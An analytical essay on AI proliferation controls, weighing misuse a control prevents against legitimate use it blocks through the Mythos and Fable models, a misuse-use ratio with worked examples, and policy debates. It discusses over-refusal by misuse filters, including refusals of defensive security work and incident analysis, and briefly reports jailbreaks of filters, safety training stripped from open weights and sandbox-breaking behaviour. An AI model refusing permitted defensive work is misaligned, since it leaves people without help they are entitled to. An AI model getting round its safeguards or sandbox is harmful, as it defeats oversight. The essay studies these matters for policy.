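# Can the spread of powerful AI be limited without losing its benefits?

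## What controls on the spread of AI are, and how they can cost benefits

Proliferation controls on artificial intelligence are rules and practices meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities from some of the people who would otherwise get them. Governments impose some, such as limits on chip exports, and companies adopt others voluntarily, such as holding back a model. The usual objection is that controls that keep a capability from criminals also keep it from people who would use it well.

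On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) traced both skills to general gains in coding and reasoning that also made the model better at repairing software. Anthropic first gave it only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This kept the model from both attackers and defenders outside that group.

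Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it serves both harmful and legitimate ends. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the developers could then fix it. But Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model one evening for a way to take over a remote machine, and they had a complete attack the next morning. In biology, a model that predicts how a genetic change affects the shell of a harmless virus helps people design gene therapies, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

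Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more people, organisations and countries, together with its adoption in their work. Access can spread in a day, but the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption is much slower because organisations need decades to rebuild their work around a new technology. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures because owners first had to redesign their factories. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that attackers don't have to reorganise in this way. Sudden wide access may therefore help attackers before it helps organisations such as hospitals.

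### Where a control can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm (such as a break-in), and that harm leads to wider damage. Controls can break the chain at several points, and at each point they restrict a different set of legitimate users.

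Chips are the earliest of these, because training and running large models takes specialised hardware. The US government restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest that chip sellers and cloud companies could also extend the customer checks they already make under American trade rules. Because chips have so many uses, restricting them affects harmless and harmful work alike: a university that models the climate loses the same hardware as a surveillance agency. Whether chip controls hold back AI capability is disputed. An analysis in Lawfare argues that three years of tightening controls produced no lasting gap between American and Chinese AI. It cites usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, where Chinese models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late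 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Those shares reflect price as well as ability, so they are weaker evidence about the gap than they appear.

A second place to act is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file of weights has the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall the file afterwards, but also that publishing it benefits research and widens access. The built-in safeguards also hold up poorly. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. People can weaken a language model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples. Some developers now train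 their models to resist this, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, how well such defences work against real attackers remains uncertain.

Keeping a model's weights private denies startups, educators and governments tools of their own, and prevents independent researchers from testing the model directly. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* names all of these groups. Keeping weights private also does less to limit the spread of AI if another developer publishes a similar model. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. By August, the estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

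The alternative to publishing a model's weights is hosted access. The model stays on its developer's servers and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can check who is asking, keep a log, refuse a request or close an account. Anderljung and Hazell point out that many safeguards may need hosted access, since people who hold the weights can strip the safeguards out. Account controls affect people who cannot prove who they are and those whose data is too sensitive to leave with a supplier. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including that of business customers. Hosted access also means that all users can lose a model at once. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Claude models on 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality (*Redeploying Fable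 5*, 2026). Public access returned on 1 July.

The developer of a hosted model can also intervene in individual requests with a misuse filter. This is software, usually a smaller AI system, that reads requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it rates as dangerous. The two models in the June episode, Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more filters. When a request to Fable 5 touched on hacking, or on most topics in biology and chemistry, an older and less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The effect varies by profession, though, and a virologist would probably trigger the filter all day even if a lawyer might never do so.

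Some of those blocks are deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to catch some probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get past. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that trick the model or its filter into giving help it should refuse. A minor jailbreak may only unlock requests within the margin, although a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. After researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's filter, Anthropic trained a stricter one that stopped the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. Filters have since become less intrusive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of about 55 percent fewer blocks in the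 November version than in the one before. But that version still refused most biology research tasks, as well as penetration testing, in which a security specialist attacks a client's systems with permission.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that better filters can solve this, because the harm often depends on facts the model does not have. A persuasive email reads the same whether a marketing team or a fraudster asked for it. Their argument is strong for emails but weaker for requests to chain several software flaws into a working attack, which far fewer people have an honest reason to make.

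Finally, a control can restrict what a wrongdoer still needs after getting help from an AI. Someone with a design for a toxin still has to buy the ingredients and make it. Anderljung and Hazell note that export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals rather than information about them. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what their customers ask for. Email providers can filter out phishing messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Measures like these leave the AI capability available to everyone, so strictly speaking they do not limit its spread. They burden other people, such as a laboratory that waits longer for an order or a sender whose honest email lands in a spam folder. Software attacks seem to offer fewer steps to control, since an attack program needs no physical ingredients.

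### Four objections under one name

People who object that controls sacrifice the benefits of AI may be making any of four claims:

1. Every control loses some benefit.
2. Controls lose more than they save.
3. The loss falls on the wrong people.
4. Enforcement needs powers that are themselves harmful.

Controls nearly always lose some benefit, as their supporters admit. Anderljung and Hazell, who favour some restrictions, warn that these may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a model from which the developer has removed knowledge of virology. It would be less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to students and to scientists who fight disease. The exceptions are mostly cases where users can get the same help elsewhere, so the control also provides very little protection. For example, Anthropic found that every model it tested, even its small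 Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack demonstration in the Amazon report.

Knowing that a control loses some benefits is not enough to judge whether it is worthwhile. Suppose a filter turns away a thousand students and one person who would otherwise have started an epidemic. The students have lost something real, but hardly anyone would want the filter removed. If that person would only have defaced a website, the filter no longer seems worth the students' loss. Judging the filter therefore requires knowing how serious the prevented harm is, whether the students had other teachers, and whether running the filter took any new government power.

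Judging whether the benefits lost to controls outweigh the harm prevented requires evidence about the size of each. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a net loss in cybersecurity, because a model that refuses to look for flaws is useless to defenders, while determined attackers train their own. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability when the possible harm is high, other measures fall short and a narrow restriction is available. They disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan largely about facts, namely how soon an attacker finds a substitute and how much defenders lose in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan also hold that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to a restriction. If they are right, a claim of net loss is as hard to support as a claim of net gain.

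People can object to who bears the losses from a control even when its overall benefits are greater. Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on releases burden toolmakers and the public for the acts of a few malicious people. Limiting access to selected defenders also leaves others out. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by June 2026, but in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks remarked that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". Schools, hospitals and small public agencies have some of the weakest defences and seem unlikely to be among the first included. However, they run software that the included organisations maintain, so being left out probably harms them less than the small number of participants suggests.

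The objection to enforcement is about power, and it would hold even if users lost nothing to a control. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, a material that is hard to get. Even so, non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so a government serious about containment would have to restrict open weights, then hosted access to capable models, and would end up licensing releases. Sytsma (2026) models the pressure behind this in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Each actor weighs what a capability is worth against the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, until the burden of keeping them out may exceed what the authorities can sustain.

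Much depends on what the rule covers. Bernardi and colleagues warn that if it covers a fixed level of ability, falling costs could one day bring individual citizens under it. A rule that covers only the strongest current systems stays manageable for longer, but it stops covering each dangerous ability as the strongest systems move beyond it. The objection has little force against a company that declines to release its own model, because that takes no state power.

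### Denied, delayed, or delivered in another form

The harm a control does also depends on whether it denies a benefit or delays it. A benefit is denied if the blocked user never gets it and nothing replaces it, and delayed if the same user gets it later. One release can delay a benefit for some users and deny it to others. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most programmers and financial analysts waited nine weeks for Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic offered to the public. An independent penetration tester was still waiting in November, because the public version's filters covered penetration testing and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited only organisations to apply for the fuller version.

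A delay with no end date is hard to tell from a denial while it lasts. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, a decision covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

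People can sometimes benefit from a powerful model without having access to it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview, and its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws the model had helped to find. The update made everyone who installed it safer, though hardly any of them could have used the model. Anthropic has since built a product on the same idea, a code scanner that runs on the restricted Mythos 5.2. Business customers outside its vetting programme can use the scanner on their own software.

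Delivery of this kind has limits. Somebody with access has to choose the software, and somebody else has to repair it. When Carlini and colleagues published in April, over 99 percent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. Attackers also learn where to look when a flaw is disclosed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours, which used to take weeks. People who are slow to install updates may therefore be worse off for a while. This kind of delivery also works only where the benefit comes as a finished product. A student who wants to understand virology can benefit from a vaccine that someone else designed, but won't learn virology from it.

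## How to weigh the misuse a control prevents against the use it prevents

Weighing a control's benefits against its harms requires measuring both on the same scale. Anderljung and Hazell proposed a way to do this in 2023, in what appears to be the first explicit statement of the problem for AI. Their "misuse-use trade-off" is the relation between the harmful use and the good use that a control prevents, and they assess it with two ratios.

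The value ratio describes the capability before anyone restricts it:

> Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

If it is above 1, the capability does more harm than good overall. The targetedness ratio describes the control, and how well it separates misuse from use:

> Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

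"Effect" here means the fraction of the harm or benefit that the control prevents when it catches a request. A refusal prevents all of the harm or benefit if the user gives up, and less if the user finds help elsewhere.

Multiplying the two ratios gives the total harm prevented divided by the total benefit lost, so a product above 1 favours the control. Anderljung and Hazell state the break-even point of 1 only for the value ratio, but it follows for the product too. In their prose, they also define targetedness as the fall in use divided by the fall in misuse, which is the inverse of their formula. That definition would give less targeted controls higher scores, which can't be what they meant, so the calculations below follow the formula.

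### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a hosted model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse. A filter blocks 95 percent of the misuse and 1 percent of the legitimate requests, so it stops 95 misuses and 9,999 legitimate uses. If everyone it refuses gives up, the filter is worth using only if the average misuse does at least about 105 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good.

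The required figure is as high as 105 because honest requests outnumber misuses by about 10,000 to 1. Even though the filter is 95 times as likely to block a given misuse as a given honest request, a small error rate still blocks many honest requests. Cutting false refusals to 0.1 percent of honest requests would lower the figure to about 10.5, while catching all 100 misuses instead of 95 would lower it only to 100.

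The harm of helping someone break into a hospital's network is probably far more than 105 times the benefit of answering a homework question, but the harm of helping write a slightly misleading advertisement probably isn't.

A product above 1 shows that a control is better than no control, but a higher product doesn't always mean a better control. Suppose one misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as one use does good. The filter above then scores about 9.5. A more cautious filter that catches only half the misuse and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of uses scores about 50. The first filter prevents harm equal to the good of 95,000 uses and blocks about 10,000 uses, while the second prevents harm equal to the good of 50,000 uses and blocks about 1,000. The first is better despite its lower score, because its net benefit is worth about 85,000 uses, compared with about 49,000 for the second.

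### What happens after a refusal

Some people the filter refuses will get the same or similar help from another model or tool, which is called substitution. The example left this out by treating everyone who was refused as giving up. Substitution changes the "effect" terms in the formula, and it can matter more than the filter's accuracy.

| Assumption | Misuses prevented | Uses lost (in full-value equivalents) | Harm-to-benefit figure needed |
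|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives up | 95 | 9,999 | about 105 |
| Four in five stopped misusers find a substitute | 19 | 9,999 | about 526 |
| Blocked users turn to a slightly weaker model and lose a tenth of the value | 95 | about 1,000 | about 10.5 |
| Both | 19 | about 1,000 | about 53 |

The filter is the same in all four rows, but the threshold it must beat to be worth using varies fiftyfold. Even if two people agree on every measured error rate, someone who thinks criminals have many alternatives and honest users have few will reject a filter that someone with the opposite view accepts.

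There is little evidence on misusers. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats the extra risk from open-weight models over closed ones as an open question. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, but a model that is nearly as good on average may still fail at the task an attacker needs.

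Legitimate users who are blocked by a control can sometimes switch to another tool. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The filters blocked a valuable use but seem to have removed little of its value. A small hospital without the hardware or staff to run such a model might have lost much more. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

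Italy provided a broader test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days. It then recovered, while Italians searched more for tools that disguise a user's location. The absolute drop was small, because only about 2.4 percent of developers made a release on a given day, and the study found no clear effect on developers' total activity or on those without an affiliation. *Beyond Code* (2025) used a different measure and found an 8.7 percent fall in productivity in the first week.

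Some of the Italians got round the ban, so *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) treats its estimate of the loss as a lower bound. It also notes that many employers forbid the tools people used to get round the ban. The studies measure a few days in 2023, when few firms had built their work around AI. A sudden loss of access would probably disrupt more people now, although they would also have more models to turn to.

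*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mathematically models how people find substitutes for an AI model that a developer withholds. It separates sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders, because an average over all three hides who is affected. It assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to what a group can do then, where q is how useful the model is to that group.

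In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If the model were equally useful to both, then after one year its release would add about 39 percent of that usefulness for those attackers and about 50 percent for defenders, since they would have expected to obtain the rest anyway. Opportunistic attackers would gain nearly all of it, because they would hardly ever find a substitute on their own. So withholding a model may be worthwhile even if it slows defenders more than it slows sophisticated attackers such as hostile states, provided it denies the model to enough opportunistic attackers.

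### Where averages mislead

The formula uses averages, which causes several problems. The most serious is that a very rare catastrophe can account for most of the average harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated what would happen if AI taught many more science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. But the 90 percent range for total expected deaths after the rise is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Experience would not narrow that range quickly, because even at a yearly risk of 1.0 percent, there is about a 90 percent chance that ten years would pass without such an epidemic.

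Past epidemics don't settle the average either. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 2,500 years of pandemics and found that deaths are extremely fat-tailed, meaning a few enormous events dominate the total. They warn against basing decisions on expected averages. A reply, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), showed that a curve with a finite average fits the same 72 epidemics about as well as one with an infinite average. The curves differ mainly in the probability of the very worst events, for which there is the least data. An infinite average would justify any control that stopped even a few misuses, however many uses it blocked, so the formula would not help choose between controls.

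A similar problem arises in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023), which weighs the benefits of faster science against the risk of engineered pandemics. Its question is broader than AI controls, but it does compare benefits and harms in a single calculation. If civilisation-ending disasters are impossible, the benefits of science outweigh the harms unless its new dangers raise yearly mortality by more than about 0.15 percentage points, and the forecasts Clancy trusts most are well below that. If extinction is possible, the answer depends on which forecasters one believes. Clancy's estimates of yearly extinction risk are 140 times higher when based on subject experts than when based on superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term predictions.

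Benefits to third parties are hard to count because they don't show up in a log of requests. Anderljung and Hazell want both averages to include effects on other people. If academics lose access to the strongest models, for instance, everyone who relies on those models loses some independent scrutiny of them. Preventing misuse has side benefits too. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it, which would make email much less useful. Counting only the direct effects therefore understates both sides, and it isn't obvious which it understates more.

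Blocking defensive uses can itself increase misuse. In the worked example, suppose that one in every hundred wrongly blocked requests would have led to a repair that stopped an attack elsewhere. The filter would then prevent 95 misuses and allow about 100 others. If all of them were equally harmful, the filter would do net damage, and the damage would grow with the harm of each misuse.

The formula also gives the uses a filter blocks the same value as the uses it lets through, but in cybersecurity the blocked uses may be worth more. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a cyber-defence competition and found that models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained security-sensitive terms, and that they refused the most critical defensive tasks most often. If blocked requests are worth five times the average, the 105 in the worked example becomes 526.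 As one response, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing each request's offensive and defensive value instead of refusing whole topics.

Finally, the sum doesn't account for how the losses are spread. Refusing 9,999 people once each scores almost the same as refusing a hundred virologists a hundred times each. The concentrated loss may be easier to fix, though, because a developer who can identify the virologists can exempt them.

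### When to restrict a capability

Perhaps because the ratios are hard to estimate, Anderljung and Hazell also rely on the three conditions mentioned earlier: measures at later stages fall short, the possible harm is large, and a restriction exists that barely affects legitimate use. The first condition adds a comparison with the alternatives, which the formula lacks. Society mostly deals with deliberate harm by limiting the damage or punishing the offender, and Anderljung and Hazell think these later measures are usually better targeted because more is known by then about what someone did. They make an exception where later measures are weak, and give nuclear weapons as an example. Defending against a nuclear weapon is very difficult, and threatening retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who has them.

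Large harm can justify a restriction in two ways. If a tool does more harm than good, a blunt restriction that makes it useless is welcome. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from people in photographs. If a tool does more good than harm but its misuse could be severe, as with software that designs drugs, the severity justifies spending more on a precise restriction.

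A control can target misuse more precisely if it considers more than one request. Anderljung and Hazell suggest flagging users who repeatedly produce suspicious output. They also favour hidden marks that identify AI-generated images, because the marks barely affect honest users but help social media platforms find and label fakes. Both ideas reduce the burden on legitimate users, although monitoring users over time reduces their privacy.

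Their example of toxin prediction shows how the conditions work together. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that generates candidate drug molecules and normally penalises those it expects to be toxic, and swapped a 1 and a 0 so that it rewarded toxicity instead. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had produced more than 40,000 molecules, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* stresses that nobody made or tested any of them. The experiment therefore showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but not whether the molecules would work as weapons.

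Anderljung and Hazell argue that some restriction is warranted here because a chemical attack could be severe and could happen almost anywhere, which makes it difficult to limit the damage afterwards. They propose keeping such programs on the developer's servers, blocking any molecule above a set level of toxicity, and approving exceptions for researchers who develop antidotes. A log of the outputs could help the police stop an attack or trace the attacker.

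The obvious weakness of this proposal is that people could build their own MegaSyn, since the two researchers made it from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell accept that some would, but still think it worthwhile to reduce the number who can. They expect controls outside AI to matter more, such as requiring custom chemical manufacturers to screen orders. The weapons specialist Margaret Kosal gives a reason to agree in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*. Making and handling a toxic chemical takes advanced skills and materials, and a new one is harder because nobody has studied its properties. Screening orders also leaves drug designers free to use their software, so it seems the better targeted of the two controls.

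In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) tried to make a restriction precise earlier, in the data. They added random errors only to the sensitive entries, so that a model trained on the data would predict badly in that region and still do well elsewhere. Deleting the most dangerous molecules doesn't work well, because a model can extrapolate to them from the rest. The method made predictions in the sensitive region less reliable in two kinds of neural network. Their test on real molecules used a harmless property, how readily a substance dissolves in fat, so it isn't yet known how well the method would work for toxicity. They also don't expect it to stop states, which could rebuild the data themselves. Safety researchers who need to recognise highly toxic molecules would get less accurate predictions for the molecules most important to their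 work.

### Attempts to estimate the trade-off

Anderljung and Hazell ended their paper by asking for empirical estimates. Three years later, nobody seems to have published an estimate of both the misuse and the legitimate use that a real AI control prevents. Most of the work has focused on the misuse.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 percent with both protected AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar materials. Together, the measures would remove about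 nine-tenths of the increase, but the estimate doesn't show how much the restrictions on AI would achieve alone. The institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that a developer could repeat for each AI model. Testers try to get past the safeguards and record how much effort it takes. A mathematical model then converts that effort into an estimate of how many would-be misusers give up. The estimate would supply the "effect on a caught misuse" that the worked example had to assume, but the method doesn't account for how much the safeguards hinder everyone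 else.

An estimate of only the harm a control prevents is still useful, because it shows how valuable the blocked use would have to be to outweigh it. On Righetti's central figures, a control that removed the entire increase in risk would be worthwhile as long as the legitimate work it blocked was worth less than about $100 billion a year. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the study gave a median increase of 6,000 expected deaths, half of Righetti's, which would lower the limit to about $50 billion. If four-fifths of the attackers stopped by the control found a substitute, Righetti's figures would give a limit of $20 billion. These sums cover only epidemics started by lone attackers, so including other kinds of biological attack would raise them.

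Commey's model includes both the misuse and the legitimate use that a control prevents, but its inputs are assumed. Keeping a model under permanent controlled access was the best policy in 18 percent of the 2,048 combinations of inputs Commey tried. Narrower input ranges cut that to 8 percent and wider ones raised it to 32 percent, so the result mostly reflects the assumptions. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders each take to find an adequate substitute. Another is how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work and how long it takes to get an exception, which developers could largely find out from their own records.

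## The case that controls cost more than they save

Nobody has measured both the harm a real AI control causes and the harm it prevents, but Kapoor and Narayanan think experience with earlier technologies suggests that controls do more harm than good. They made this case in May 2026, in their later essay for the Knight Institute, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) admired their view that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, but asked what would follow if that view was wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan read him as concluding that AI is not normal and therefore leaning towards stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

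### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan accept some controls. They object to "extraordinary" interventions, which have one or more of these marks:

1. They restrict people because of harm that someone expects, before anyone has demonstrated it.
2. They restrict people who are not responsible for the harm.
3. They bypass normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

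An intervention with any of these marks can still be justified, but each mark means it needs a stronger justification, and a stronger one still if a milder measure would work. The directive that took Fable 5 offline, three weeks after the essay appeared, had all three marks. The government acted on a reported jailbreak rather than an attack, barred every foreign national, and did this through a letter from the Commerce Department.

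By the same standard, Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and say it could give defenders time to prepare. They call chip export controls modest, because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports, but doubt that these controls do much to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Mostly they want governments to invest in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, no matter who has the dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, this includes using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people who report flaws in them. In biology, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

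Some of these measures, such as screening DNA orders, also burden honest people because of a few possible terrorists. DNA screening must therefore differ from restricting a model in the size of the burden, not in who bears it. Its burden is small, since it mostly just delays researchers and leaves them free to use any model they like.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also invoke the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who finds forecasts of AI catastrophe unconvincing could use this principle to reject a licensing law. But the principle is harder to apply when one person's freedom may endanger another. People who find the forecasts convincing never agreed to the risk of a model's release, and their objection seems just as reasonable.

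### Whether enforcement has to escalate

Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, because its main techniques are public and rival states can match the strongest models within months. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* similarly compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt.

Controls will therefore leak. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a government determined to stop the leaks to keep adding powers, from limits on open-weight models to a licence for each release. It might even restrict where AI researchers can move. States built the nuclear regime once, but new dual-use digital technologies will keep appearing, and each could bring demands for similar controls. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. If supporters can't, Kapoor and Narayanan expect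 the demands to grow as AI improves.

Events in 2026 support this prediction only in part. According to the Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, the US administration first responded to Mythos Preview in early May by proposing compulsory vetting of models before release, like the approval process for new drugs. The executive order of 2 June was milder, and set up voluntary federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued ten days later, was much harsher. The government lifted this ban on 30 June, but AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes the commerce secretary's terms, under which Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future model releases as well.

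The directive also doesn't fit the mechanism Kapoor and Narayanan describe, in which leaks force a government to tighten its controls. It applied to two hosted models but not to the Chinese open-weight models that could do similar things. A government trying to contain those capabilities would have had to address the Chinese models too.

The episode is better evidence of what can go wrong when officials act outside normal lawmaking. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the directive. In an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that when the aviation regulator grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule applies and what it must fix, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Stamos thought officials had either overreacted to a report they didn't fully understand or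 used it to punish a company they disliked, and without a published standard, outsiders could not tell which.

### Relying on one barrier

"Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint," Kapoor and Narayanan write. If the main defence is to keep strong models away from attackers, it could fail suddenly when someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one. They expect the damage to be greater if society has neglected its other defences.

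The argument depends on that last condition, because a control that fails leaves people no worse off than if it had never existed, unless they relied on it and prepared less. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that this is happening, and that restrictions on access draw money and attention away from security repairs. It cites the administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's work in 2027, but offers no evidence that the restrictions led to the proposed cut.

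Kapoor and Narayanan give an older reason for the neglect of resilience. It needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government has become bad at all of these. Restricting a company is easier, because the president can do it alone and the company bears most of the burden. It seems plausible that a government that had restricted a company would feel it had dealt with the problem. But a restriction can also help with repairs. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations time to fix their software first, and Anthropic donated money and model usage to support the work.

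### Who gains power from restrictions

Controls can also concentrate power. In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan predict that limiting who can build or distribute strong models would leave fewer suppliers. If thousands of applications then relied on the same model, one weakness could expose all of them, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread between computers running Microsoft Windows. The limits would also hinder independent safety research.

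A company that controls a model can also change what its users get without telling them. The Stimson Center reports that Anthropic did this with Fable 5 when requests looked like attempts at distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. At first, Anthropic passed these requests to an older model without notifying the user, although it did notify users whose requests triggered its other filters. AI researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The quick reversal suggests that public criticism has some influence, but only when people find out about the change.

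The concentration argument is in tension with the claim that controls leak. If equally good models are easy to get elsewhere, a restriction gives little power to those who impose it. The heavy use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter suggests that most customers have alternatives. Concentration is therefore a stronger objection to controls on the best models, as long as nobody else can match them.

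In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe worries that if American companies stop publishing strong open-weight models, much of the democratic world may come to depend on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. Some of those models would run commands on important servers. Saxe thinks this danger far outweighs the help that American open-weight models would give attackers, but he doesn't estimate the size of either.

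### What defenders lose

Saxe calls restriction "a losing battle", mainly because defenders can make better use of a strong public model than attackers can. Defenders are far more numerous and have more computing hardware. They also control the software that attackers target, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers gain less from AI because they can already break into almost any organisation without it. Saxe adds that attackers are unlikely to depend on hosted models, where the developer can watch and block them, when they can take an open-weight model and remove its safety training.

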